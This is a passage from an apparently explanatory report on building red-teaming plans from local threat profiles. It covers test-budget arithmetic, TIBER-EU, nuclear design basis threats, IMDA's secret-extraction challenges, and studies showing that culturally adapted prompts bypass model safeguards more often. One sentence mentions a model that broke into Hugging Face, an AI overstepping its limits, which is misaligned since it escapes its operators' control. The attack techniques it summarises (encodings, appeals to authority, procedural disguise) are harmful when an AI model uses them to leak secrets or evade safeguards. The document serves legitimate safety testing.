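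Their expertise doesn't protect them from overconfidence either. The officials Friedman surveyed assess threats for a living, many of them in rich countries, and they were about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Morgan's warning about prediction applies especially to AI catastrophes, because they depend on human behaviour and there are few past cases to learn from.

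Global authors have an advantage in judging rare and severe threats, because they can pay specialists to study dangers that no district has experienced. This advantage doesn't extend to judging how often a phone line drops in one district or what a health worker does when it drops.

Developers could use the same safeguards as a local panel by giving their experts calibration questions, publishing disagreements and letting outsiders challenge the list. Touzet and colleagues suggest that independent experts audit developers' risk models. A mistake in a global list can affect far more people than one in a district's profile, but many more researchers are likely to read the global list and look for mistakes. A mistake in the district's profile may go unnoticed for years unless the office pays an outsider to check it.

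## How does a threat profile become a red-teaming plan?

A threat profile ranks dangers, but a red team also needs to know how many times to test for each one, who the testers should pretend to be, and who will judge the replies. The team can start by dividing its test attempts in proportion to the harm each threat could cause.

### Dividing up the attempts

Suppose the health workers' assistant is a success, and the regional government opens it to the public as a general phone service. People now ask it about money and local politics as well as medicine, so the region draws up a new profile. The profile lists four threats, and the region can afford 1,000 test attempts. All the figures are invented:

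| Threat | Relevant uses per year | Chance that someone acts on a bad answer | Severity | Weight | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a weapon | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 125 |
| Wrong dose after a mistranslation | 200,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 40,000 | 500 |
| Help with mobile-money fraud | 50,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 10,000 | 125 |
| Incitement against a local group | 1,000 | 0.2 | 100 | 20,000 | 250 |

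One unit of severity is the harm from a typical theft from a mobile-money account. A wrong dose scores only 2 on average because most wrong doses cause no lasting harm. A threat's weight is the product of its first three figures. The weights add up to 80,000, so a threat with a weight of 40,000 gets half the attempts.

These weights resemble the expected harm in the health office's profile, but they leave out how often the assistant gives a bad answer, because the testers don't know that yet. Once they measure it, the region can estimate the yearly harm. If 1 percent of answers about doses are wrong, the harm is 200,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 2, or 400 units. The same failure rate for weapons help would mean only 100 units. This is why Touzet and colleagues treat a model's capability score as an input to a risk estimate, not as a measure of risk.

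### The chance of finding a failure

The formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance of finding at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* independent attempts and a failure rate of *p*. If the failure rate is 1 percent for every threat, an equal split gives each threat 250 attempts and about a 92 percent chance of revealing a failure. The profile's split raises that chance to 99 percent for wrong doses, the region's worst threat, and leaves it at 92 percent for incitement. The chance falls to 72 percent for weapons help and for fraud.

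This is a poor trade if the region only wants to find one failure of each kind. The average chance of detection, weighted by threat, is 91.9 percent with the equal split and 90.5 percent with the profile's split. The extra 250 attempts on wrong doses add little because the first 250 would probably have found a failure. A less uneven split than the profile's, with about 335 attempts for wrong doses, 265 for incitement and 200 for each of the others, would raise the average to about 93 percent.

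The result reverses when failures are rarer. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the profile's split has an average detection chance of 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for the equal split. Following the profile closely therefore makes most sense when the budget is small compared with the number of attempts needed to find a failure. It also helps a team that wants to measure a problem or find its causes, which usually takes more than one failure. At a 1 percent failure rate, 500 attempts produce five failures on average.

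The plan should also take into account what the region already knows. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and the places where more testing would make the most difference. If a trial has already shown that about 1 percent of answers about doses are wrong, the region may learn less from another 500 attempts than from starting to test for incitement.

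The formula can also make a test look stronger than it is. Suppose the 500 attempts on wrong doses consist of 50 questions, each worded ten ways. If the assistant handles all ten wordings of a question alike, the test is only as informative as 50 attempts, and the chance of finding a failure drops from 99 to 39 percent.

### Changing one number

Severity is probably the hardest figure to defend. Suppose some members of the region's panel think incitement could lead to a massacre and persuade the others to raise its severity from 100 to 1,000. Incitement now gets 769 attempts, wrong doses get 154, and weapons help and fraud get about 38 each. The chance of finding a failure in weapons help falls to 32 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the assistant.

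To allow for such disagreements, Murray and colleagues run many simulations with values drawn from the experts' ranges. The region could more simply work out its plan twice, once with the lowest plausible severity and once with the highest. Wrong doses get four times as many attempts as fraud in both plans, so the region can rely on that ratio. Because it can't rely on the number for incitement, it might hold back some attempts until the first results arrive.

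### A minimum for severe threats

Reserving a minimum share of the tests for severe threats would limit such swings. Suppose the region sets a *minimum allocation* of 250 attempts for weapons help and splits the other 750 by weight. The table compares the plans, with the chance of finding at least one failure at a 1 percent failure rate:

| Plan | Weapons help | Wrong dose | Fraud | Incitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
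| Equal split | 250 (92%) | 250 (92%) | 250 (92%) | 250 (92%) |
| Profile | 125 (72%) | 500 (99%) | 125 (72%) | 250 (92%) |
| Profile, with incitement ten times as severe | 38 (32%) | 154 (79%) | 38 (32%) | 769 (over 99%) |
| Profile, with a minimum for weapons help | 250 (92%) | 429 (99%) | 107 (66%) | 214 (88%) |
| Profile, with both changes | 250 (92%) | 120 (70%) | 30 (26%) | 600 (over 99%) |

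The minimum guarantees a set number of weapons tests, however severe incitement is judged to be. This leaves fewer tests for other threats, and fraud is affected most. With both changes, the region would probably miss a fraud problem that the equal split would probably have found.

The region can base the minimum on the failure rate it wants to catch. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3/*p* attempts, where *p* is the failure rate. That is 300 attempts for a rate of 1 percent and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent may still be far too high for weapons help, but using the region's whole budget to test for it would give only a 63 percent chance of seeing a failure.

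Other industries set much stricter limits for their worst failures. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires that faults severe enough to prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No local red team could demonstrate a failure rate close to that low, so the developer, which has more staff and automated tests, has to supply most of the evidence on weapons. The region's 250 attempts are still useful for checking whether its own additions, such as a translation system, have weakened the developer's safeguards.

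### Personas, languages, channels and judges

Two teams could run the same number of attempts for the same threat and learn very different things. Murray and colleagues describe a cyberattack scenario by its actor, its target and its vector, which is the route the attack takes. The region needs similar details for each threat, although for honest mistakes the actor is an ordinary user:

| Threat | Whom the tester plays | Language and channel | Who judges the reply |
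|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | Someone with harmful intentions and little training | English and the main local language, by text | A specialist from the developer or the government |
| Wrong dose | A parent or health worker in a hurry | Two mixed languages, by voice on a weak line | A nurse who speaks both languages |
| Fraud | A swindler, or a customer asking whether a message is genuine | The languages people use in text messages | Fraud staff from a mobile-money company |
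| Incitement | A campaigner before an election | Local languages, with text for reading out on the radio | Members of the targeted group and of other groups |

Covering these details uses up attempts quickly. If the region divides its 500 attempts on wrong doses equally among five languages, and the assistant mistranslates doses in only one of them, only 100 attempts can reveal the problem. At a 1 percent failure rate in that language, the chance of finding it is 63 percent. The region should therefore concentrate on the languages where mistranslation seems most likely and would do the most harm.

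The choice of judge can matter as much as the number of attempts. If a model gives a wrong dose in 1 percent of its answers, a test of 500 attempts has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. A judge who overlooks half of the wrong doses lowers that chance to 92 percent, which is almost the same effect as halving the test. An annotator who reads only an English translation could miss a wrong dose if the translation hides the error. In tests for incitement, judges from outside the region may not recognise an insult, and local judges may disagree about it. The region should record these disagreements, because a majority vote could hide the view of the group under threat.

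A phone call that a nurse has to judge also costs far more than an automated text prompt. If the difference is large, the region should divide its budget, rather than its attempts, in proportion to the weights. Wrong doses would then get fewer attempts than in the first table.

### Threat-led tests of financial firms

Financial regulators in the European Union already have a procedure for turning threats into tests. The procedure, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), consists of controlled cyberattacks on a firm's working systems. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the steps.

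Many large financial firms must run such tests. Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) explains that an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires these tests, which it calls *threat-led penetration testing*, at least every three years. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) cover the banks that matter most to the financial system, payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, stock exchanges with the largest market shares and some large insurers. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test.

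A TIBER-EU test has six main steps:

1. A national authority or an industry body describes the threats to the country's financial sector. The ECB strongly recommends this general report but doesn't require it.
2. The firm lists its critical functions, such as making payments, and sets targets for the testers to reach.
3. An outside intelligence company spends about four weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers, then proposes a range of scenarios.
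4. The firm chooses at least three scenarios after hearing from the intelligence company, the testers and a test manager from the authority.
5. The testers carry out the attacks over at least 12 weeks. The staff who defend the firm's systems don't know about the test.
6. The testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. The authority then certifies that the test followed the rules.

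The general report in the first step gives every intelligence company the same starting point. A health ministry could likewise describe the threats that AI medical assistants face across the country. Each health office would then only need to add what is specific to its own deployment.

The rules are stricter about who identifies the threats than about who carries out the attacks. An outside company must always provide the threat intelligence, whereas firms other than the most important banks may sometimes use their own testers. That company's team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in threat intelligence and a colleague with at least two. The ECB warns that a company that covers few languages may miss a significant share of the relevant information. An AI developer or deployer that picks its own threats has much more freedom to avoid embarrassing ones.

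TIBER-EU also sets a kind of minimum allocation. Its three scenarios must together include an attack that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information, so a firm can't devote the whole test to the kind of damage it finds easiest to imagine. One of the three may be a "scenario-X", which need not be based on intelligence about known threats and can explore attacks that nobody has seen yet. The region could likewise keep some of its 1,000 attempts for threats missing from its profile.

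A TIBER-EU test differs from the region's plan mainly in depth. The team spends three months on a few long scenarios, each running from the first break-in to the final target. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences further in, but it must record this help. An AI team could do something similar by showing health workers a wrong dose in a training exercise to see whether anyone notices. This would test the people around the assistant, which a thousand separate prompts would not do.

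The authority's certificate for a TIBER-EU test lets regulators in other countries accept the test, so a bank with branches in several countries doesn't have to repeat it in each one. The certificate shows that the firm followed the procedure. It contains no score, and nobody passes or fails the test. The test manager can refuse certification if, for example, someone compromises the secrecy of the test. According to the text of DORA that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, certificates are only for this mutual recognition and don't prevent regulators from following up. The ECB describes the tests as snapshots, not comprehensive assessments.

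The whole process can take more than a year, because a firm may need six months to prepare and at least another four to write its reports and plan repairs. A district health office has far too few resources for this, and the European Commission wants to restrict the tests to firms for which they are justified. The full procedure would better suit an AI assistant that serves millions of people. The rules show that regulators consider threat-led testing workable for large firms, but they don't show that tests based on threat intelligence find more weaknesses than a standard list would.

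### The design basis threat for nuclear sites

Nuclear regulators face a harder problem, since they have to decide how strong an attack a site must withstand. Many use a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a site's security must defeat, including their number, weapons, skills and possible help from staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency's non-binding 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, explains how governments can write one. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, also starts from a description of threats.

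The government first assesses the threats to nuclear security in the whole country, using information from sources such as intelligence agencies, the police, customs officers and the sites' operators. It then turns this assessment into a design basis threat through five tasks:

1. Remove attackers who lack the ability to cause unacceptable harm, or who have neither the motive nor the intention.
2. Group the remaining attackers into types, each with a realistic combination of traits.
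3. Adjust these types for policy reasons, such as cost or a wish to be cautious.
4. Fit them to a particular site, taking account of its location, its design and any local threats.
5. Consult the other authorities and affected parties, then settle the final version.

In the first task, officials shouldn't drop an attacker from the threat profile just because the site's present security would stop them. Otherwise, the operator might later decide the security is unnecessary and remove it. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If the region leaves weapons help out of its plan because the current model always refuses, nobody may think to test a cheaper replacement for it.

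The IAEA also urges caution before removing a highly capable attacker who only seems to lack a motive. Officials should record their reasons for every removal and reconsider if new information appears. An AI team could easily do the same, which would let an outsider see whether the team left out a threat for a good reason or for convenience.

The second task prevents officials from combining the most extreme traits of every group into one imaginary enemy. A red team could make this mistake by inventing a user with a scientist's knowledge, a politician's audience and a swindler's contacts. The assistant might fail against such a person, but the team would learn little about the risk from anyone likely to call.

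The policy adjustments in the third task make the political choices visible. Caution usually raises the assumed strength of the attackers, while concern about cost may lower it. The region's severity scores contain similar choices, but a reader who sees only the final weights can't tell whether the panel raised a score because of evidence or caution. Recording the evidence-based score separately from any policy adjustment would make arguments about the plan easier to settle.

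A design basis threat also limits what an operator has to handle. Above that limit, the main responsibility passes to the state, which has more resources and must include these stronger attackers in its contingency plans, though the operator may still have to help. Treating weapons help this way would be better than making it compete with wrong doses for the same 1,000 attempts. The region could run its 250 attempts as a check and leave the rest to the developer or a national AI safety institute. But this only works if one of them has agreed to do the testing. Otherwise, each may assume that another has done it.

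Operates use the design basis threat to write attack scenarios with the regulator, then design security measures to defeat them. The regulator evaluates the plan and may have to approve it before the site can operate. This takes more money and skill from both sides than following fixed rules. For less dangerous materials and sites, governments can therefore write a simpler *representative threat statement*. The regulator uses it to choose standard security measures, and operators carry them out without seeing the threat information.

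A health ministry could divide the work in a similar way. A service with millions of users would write its own tests from its own threat profile, while a small clinic would run a short set of tests the ministry had based on threats common in the region. The clinic's tests wouldn't come from its own threat profile, but they would probably suit it better than a global default, and the clinic wouldn't need a panel of experts.

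The comparison with AI has limits. Banks and nuclear sites use these procedures against deliberate attackers, but a mistranslated dose is an accident, and intelligence agencies can't help to predict it. The region would do better to use process analysis to find where such errors could occur. Both industries also have regulators with power over the organisations they supervise. If nobody can make the region run its plan or act on the results, it may quietly drop the most expensive tests.

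Threats can also change faster than a plan. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, and an earlier one after a serious incident or a change in the site's work. It recommends that governments agree in advance on higher alert levels, each with extra security measures that operators can put in place quickly. The region could likewise prepare extra incitement tests and run them in the weeks before an election, when the 1,000 relevant uses a year in its profile might all occur in a single month.

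## What have locally grounded red-teaming exercises found?

In four large exercises since 2024, testers have made AI systems fail in ways that depended on the languages, customs and prejudices of Asian and African countries. The organisers chose most of the threats and differed mainly in how much they let the testers add. None of the exercises started from a threat profile for a single deployment.

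### Stereotypes in nine countries

Two weeks before IMDA's 2024 challenge, the testers met online to discuss which kinds of bias mattered most in their own countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the organisers asked each of them for at least ten examples. The testers then voted on their country's main concerns:

| Country | Top three concerns, in order |
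|---|---|
| China | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | Gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | Race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
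| Thailand | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age |

The discussion began with nine categories that IMDA had adapted from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of test questions about prejudices in the United States. IMDA's only change to BBQ's list was to replace physical appearance with geography. This was a good change, since five of the nine countries chose geography. South Korea's testers then added physical appearance back, so their local addition was already in the American benchmark. India's choice of caste was the only one missing from both lists.

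Twenty-one of the 27 choices in the table fall under headings that BBQ already had. This is partly because the testers started from a similar list, but it also suggests that global headings can cover many local concerns. The content under a heading can still differ a lot. Vietnam's testers, for example, worried about prejudice against young people, because Vietnamese society gives more respect to the old.

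The vote had a limited effect on the tests. IMDA merged the concerns into four categories for every country and added a fifth for concerns unique to one country. Testers earned bonus points for finding bias in at least four of the five. India's testers could cover three categories with caste, religion and gender, but to earn the bonus they also had to find bias about geography or socio-economic status, which they had ranked lower. IMDA had already chosen bias as the theme, so no country could rank fraud or bad medical advice above it.

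The voters were also a small group. The University of Tokyo (2024) reported that Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the country's AI safety institute and a deep learning association. IMDA accepts that so few experts may not represent all of a country's cultures and languages.

The testers flagged more responses in their regional languages than in English, and annotators accepted a larger share of them as biased:

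| Language | Flagged | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |

Regional languages accounted for 69.4 percent of the accepted responses. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that the testers' language skills also affected the result. Differences between annotators may also have contributed, since people affiliated with IMDA judged the English responses, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. IMDA found that annotators differed on what counted as bias and that acceptance rates varied considerably between countries.

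Testers obtained 86.1 percent of the accepted responses with a single prompt, so producing a biased answer didn't require a long conversation. However, the scoring rules encouraged short attempts. A success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points for two prompts, one point for three, and nothing for more.

Many of the successful prompts sounded positive. Models that might have refused to name the poorest city or the ugliest people named the richest city or the prettiest people. In Hindi, models associated the regions of Bihar and Kashmir with crime. A Thai team gave a model a false and insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom often describes someone whose experience has made them clever, but a reviewer who didn't know Thai would probably have missed the mistake.

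Other cases were less convincing. Some testers forced a model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects the model may have picked whichever group came first. Testers could have checked this by reversing the order.

The models included Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which were current in 2024. Newer versions may do better or worse, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

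### Hidden passwords in 14 countries

For the 2026 challenge, IMDA built seven simulated applications, including a vending machine and a coding assistant, and hid a secret string of text in each. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make the applications reveal the secrets. This format avoids much of the disagreement between annotators, because it is usually clear whether a secret has appeared on the screen.

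Judging by its report, IMDA chose data leakage without a vote or workshop, though it may have consulted the countries informally. Its stated reason is that applications have the most direct contact with users and may hold personal or company data. Erica Liaw, a manager at IMDA, gave GovInsider a similar reason. Six months before the challenge, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025) reported that IMDA was adding data leakage to one of its own testing programmes.

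In January 2025, between the two challenges, IMDA described bias, toxic content, invented facts and data disclosure as universal risks that most AI testing already covered. The themes of both challenges are on this list. Data leakage could harm a bank or clinic in any of the 14 countries, so it was a reasonable theme, but the challenge can't show whether those countries would have put it first.

The testers did choose their own methods of attack. IMDA sorted these into four types and calculated how often each succeeded, as a share of all attempts:

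| Method | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request in wording the application understands poorly | 48% | 59% |
| Using unusual spellings or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local social conventions | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical or procedural task | 46% | 47% |

Attacks that used unusual spellings and encodings worked far better in regional languages than in English, while attacks that used technical disguises worked about equally well in both. Attacks based on social conventions were less successful in regional languages than in English, which is surprising because local knowledge should help most with these. The regional figures are averages across all the countries, so a few languages could account for these differences.

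Singapore's testers found that casual, everyday Malay extracted secrets more easily than formal Malay translated from English, but a Japanese tester succeeded by writing in the style of an official document. Vietnamese testers solved their easy tasks within 30 minutes but had much less success using Vietnamese prompts on applications set up for other languages, such as Malay. A red team therefore seems to need native speakers even when somebody else has chosen the threat.

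In one Cambodian test, a tester obtained a secret on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts with the same question in English. This is an extreme example, and the applications were also inconsistent within a single language, with the same Khmer question revealing one secret but not another. The applications ran on two fairly small open models, and IMDA connects many of the leaks to weak security, so a well-protected commercial product might do much better.

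### Harms missing from the form

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (*Going PLACES*, 2026) let testers report harms that the organisers hadn't listed. The team, most of them from Google, studied AI systems that generate images from written descriptions, working with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and two smaller Indian cities, one in Karnataka and one in Punjab. They avoided capitals and India's largest cities to reach people whose lives AI safety research rarely covers.

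Students attended workshops on AI safety. They then wrote descriptions that seemed harmless, looked at 12 images for each and submitted any image they considered harmful. Lecturers supervised them and checked their entries. The project collected 26,139 pairs of descriptions and images from more than 500 people.

For each image, students filled in a form that listed four types of harm: sexual content, violence, stereotypes and bias, and hate or harassment. They could also choose "Other" and explain the problem in their own words. About 15 percent of the entries, or roughly 4,000, included such an explanation of either the harm or the method of attack. These answers revealed several kinds of harm that weren't on the form:

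| Kind of harm | What an image showed |
|---|---|
| Breaking religious rules | People wearing sandals in a temple |
| Omens and taboos | A monitor lizard inside an Indian house; fishermen from Ghana's Ga people at work on a Tuesday |
| Breaking local laws or customs | An Indian flag as a sofa cover |
| Erasing a culture | A white man operating on a sheep, instead of a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people |

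Some of these harms could be serious. For example, a picture that insults a religion could increase tension between communities. Others are harder to treat as safety failures. Someone who asks for a picture of a lizard in a house presumably wants one, and most people wouldn't want the model to refuse. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in such cases. The form didn't ask how severe each harm was, so the answers suggest threats a local profile might include but don't show which are most serious.

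"Other" appeared in more than 20 percent of the entries from Ghana and Punjab but in only 0.3 percent of those from Nigeria (about 15 entries), so the researchers left Nigeria out of this part of the analysis. Yet at one of the project's discussions, Nigerian students had objected to a picture of a cat's eye because many people in Nigeria associate cats with witchcraft. This harm doesn't fit any of the four types. The low figure may therefore reflect how students in Kano used the form rather than a lack of local harms.

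The analysis may also have left out some harms. A language model sorted the written answers into themes before two researchers reviewed them, and the researchers dropped any harm that came up fewer than five times. They warn that the model may have missed some non-Western themes.

To see what local testers added, the team compared their data with an earlier online contest, Adversarial Nibbler, which used the same form. More than half of that contest's participants were probably in North America. Only 83 descriptions appear in both collections, but a new description doesn't necessarily reveal a new kind of failure. The earlier contest had also found images that broke religious rules about food, and a higher share of its descriptions mentioned something specific to a culture (74 percent, compared with 58 percent of the students' descriptions). The two groups differed in the subjects they chose,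 with the online contestants referring more to art and the students more to food, places, rituals and law.

The researchers also ran the students' images through ShieldGemma 2, an automatic safety filter, which classed 55.5 percent of them as safe. The filter checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so it would probably miss religious offences. It also classed as safe 85 percent of the images that students had marked as sexually explicit, even though it checks for sexual content. Its threshold for that harm was therefore higher than the students'.

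Exercises like this can be hard on participants. In Punjab, where the budget included a counsellor, about 39 percent of the students used the service. All the testers were university students, who are younger, better educated and probably more familiar with Western media than most people around them. The image generators they tested, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, are now old, and newer ones may draw the Ewe surgeon correctly.

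### A public contest in African languages

In March 2026, GSMA (2026), an association of mobile phone operators, announced a contest to find safety failures in language models made for or used in Africa. It ran the contest with Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. Anyone in the world could enter, and the prizes totalled $5,000. The 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks. The organisers kept 4,216 of these as a benchmark, which was published on 29 July, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026).

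GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* gives the leading categories:

| Category | Approximate number of tests | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 610 | 14.5% |
| Illegal activity | 550 | 13.0% |
| Misinformation | 390 | 9.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 390 | 9.3% |
| Unsafe medical advice | 325 | 7.7% |
| Bias and discrimination | 295 | 7.0% |
| Violence | 265 | 6.3% |
| Hate and harassment | 255 | 6.1% |

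The organisers set these categories in advance. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) gave contestants files that listed the types of attack, the risk categories and the sub-categories. It also told them that they would be judged partly on classifying each attack correctly and could lose points for mistakes. A contestant who found an unfamiliar harm therefore had good reason to file it under an existing category.

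The shares don't show which threats matter most to Africans either. Harmful instructions received more than twice the share they would have had in an equal split among the 16 categories (about 6 percent each), but contestants chose what to attack and may have preferred categories in which the models failed easily. The scoring also rewarded variety, which would have evened out the shares. Language coverage was uneven too, with four of the benchmark's 18 African languages (Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo) accounting for 78 percent of the tests.

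Contestants could still bring local detail into their attacks, and they earned credit for cultural specificity. The judges, however, were the language models Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, with Claude Sonnet settling disagreements, according to meganomaly (2026) in *Final Scores Are Live*, a post on Zindi's forum. A model unfamiliar with a local custom may not detect when a reply violates it, so this process could have removed some of the most locally specific attacks.

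The contestants attacked open models built for African languages, several of them small, rather than the big commercial chatbots. The results are therefore more relevant to a clinic that runs a small model on its own computer than to one that uses a large remote model. But about 325 of the benchmark's tests concern unsafe medical advice, and a health office could run those that match its languages and patients on whatever assistant it has.

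### Why these counts aren't failure rates

The 4,216 tests in the African benchmark are about 10 percent of the attacks submitted. The organisers removed duplicates, counted only one submission from each participant or team, and kept only attacks that worked reliably. The 10 percent is therefore not an attack success rate, and the models in the contest should fail nearly all of the tests.

The 60.4 percent from Singapore's 2024 challenge is also easy to misread, because it leaves out every response that testers didn't flag. Suppose a tester sends 500 prompts and flags 20 replies, and an annotator accepts 12 of them. The acceptance rate is 60 percent, but confirmed failures make up only 2.4 percent of all attempts. IMDA's 2026 figures count all attempts, but those attempts came from trained testers trying to extract secrets. A health office that wants to know how often its assistant gives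 bad advice would need to check a random sample of real conversations.

One leaked password or one student's comment is enough to show that a failure exists, and the four exercises produced thousands of such examples. Many required knowledge that a developer's own staff might not have had.

It is much harder to say whether default tests would have missed these failures. A standard test might have exposed the same weakness with a different prompt, or a developer might already have known about it. To find out, the organisers would have had to run standard safety tests on the same systems and compare the results, but none reports doing so. Experiments that pair local tests with translated ones provide better evidence.

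## Do locally written tests reveal failures that translated tests miss?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Choi and colleagues. They took English requests for harmful content and made a plain translation and a culturally adapted version of each in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. When they gave both versions to four open models, every model gave harmful replies more often to the adapted prompts in every language, by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

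Both versions ask for the same kind of harm, so this experiment shows what adaptation adds to translation. The evidence on whether locally derived tests add anything further is weaker.

### One request, two versions

The English requests came from at least six public test sets. The team kept only the requests that six frontier models all placed in the same harm category, and built 500 pairs for each language. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and GPT-4.1 classified each reply as harmful or not.

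Pairing matters because models refuse some kinds of request more readily than others. If the translated set had been mostly requests for weapons and the adapted set mostly requests for insults, the scores could have differed for reasons unrelated to culture.

The table gives the average attack success rate across the four models:

| Language | Translated | Adapted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
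| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 9.1 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 8.5 |

The 16 differences range from 2.6 to 18.6 points. With 500 prompts in each version, chance could produce a gap of about 6 points in any one comparison, so the smallest differences mean little by themselves. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for all 16 differences being in the same direction, although they aren't fully independent because all four models answered the same prompts.

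Adapting the prompts also changed which model looked safer. On the translated Korean prompts, Gemma 3 gave harmful replies less often than Qwen 2.5 (19.6 percent compared with 22.2 percent). On the adapted prompts, it gave them more often (34.4 percent compared with 30.6 percent). The same reversal occurred in Thai. A Korean clinic that used the translated test to choose between the two models would have picked the one that did worse on the prompts adapted to Korea.

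The adapted prompts had higher success rates in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. The largest exception was Korean requests for false information, where the adapted prompts' success rate was 15.5 points lower. The categories average about 42 prompts each, so the figure for any single category is rough.

### Why the adapted prompts succeeded more often

GPT-4.1 also scored every prompt for realism, rating plausibility and fit to the intended harm category from 0 to 5 and cultural depth from 0 to 3. The translated prompts averaged only 0.17 for cultural depth, while the adapted ones averaged between 1.40 in Thai and 2.51 in Khmer.

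However, the adapted prompts also fitted their harm categories better. The translated Japanese prompts for toxic language scored 0.56 out of 5 for fit, compared with 4.25 for the adapted ones. A prompt that doesn't clearly ask for a harm is less likely to produce it, so some of the extra harmful replies in that category may have come from clearer requests rather than cultural content.

Fit probably doesn't explain the whole result. It hardly improved in Thai, where attack success rose most, and it improved most in Japanese, where attack success rose least. Gains in cultural depth don't predict the size of the effect either, since Thai had the smallest gain. Four languages are too few to show which feature of the adapted prompts raised attack success.

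The experiment has other possible weaknesses. Choi and colleagues report that experts reviewed the adapted prompts for naturalness but mention no such review of the translations, so clumsy translations may have confused the models. GPT-4.1 judged realism and success, and a bias in favor of local detail could have raised both scores. Adaptation can also change how bad a harm is. An article insulting people from one Korean province may do less damage than one insulting black people in New York, but both count equally as successes.

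This is fairly good evidence that translated tests understate how often small open models fail. The four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and none is from 2026, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

### Do local threats add more than local details?

*XL-SafetyBench*, by Choi and colleagues (not the group that ran the paired experiment), comes closer to this question because half of its harm types are specific to one country. Prompts for the shared harm types also contain local details, so the comparison is roughly between adapted tests and locally derived ones.

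Across ten leading models, attacks succeeded 44.2 percent of the time for the shared harm types and 45.3 percent for the country-specific ones, a small difference. The ten models also ranked in the same order on both halves. This would make sense if a model's refusals of different harms depend largely on one shared mechanism, as some research suggests.

The way the team selected prompts may have hidden part of the difference. They kept only attack prompts that had already worked on one of three other models, which removed easily refused requests from both halves of the benchmark and probably made the halves more alike. The average also doesn't show which local harms a model will assist with. If a model fails many of the shared tests, a developer can guess that it will fail on *jeonse* fraud too, but a Korean housing agency would want to check.

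The country a test came from mattered more than whether its threat was unique to that country. Attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on American prompts and 48.2 percent of the time on Spanish prompts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 4.0 and 4.2 percent. A Spanish bank that relied on the American results would have thought the two models about equally resistant. But each country in the benchmark has only one language, so nobody can tell whether the language or the local content caused the change.

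*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent gap. It tested 24 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,954 harmful requests in Thai. About half are translations from an English test set, and the rest concern Thai people, institutions or customs. The Thai-specific requests consistently succeeded more often than the translated ones.

These requests don't come in pairs, however, and the two halves cover different harms. Models did relatively badly on Thai social and cultural harms, a category with no counterpart in the English set. The models may lack local knowledge, or these requests may be milder, giving models less reason to refuse them. One subcategory is bad manners, with prompts based on an official guide to Thai etiquette.

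Another subcategory covers content that might weaken reverence for the monarchy. Ukarapol and colleagues left its 65 prompts out of the public version to comply with Thai regulations. So local authors can test for harms that a global list lacks, but some of what they classify as harmful may be political speech that people elsewhere would want a model to allow.

*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, includes translated prompts, adapted prompts and prompts written by local authors. The adapted and locally written prompts both drew more harmful replies than the translated ones, and more off-target replies, in which the model misunderstood the request or strayed from it. *TukaBench* attributes the effect to the African names, institutions and situations in both kinds of prompt. This suggests that adaptation, which is cheaper than drawing up a new list of threats, may provide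 much of the benefit of local writing.

### When the model doesn't understand the language

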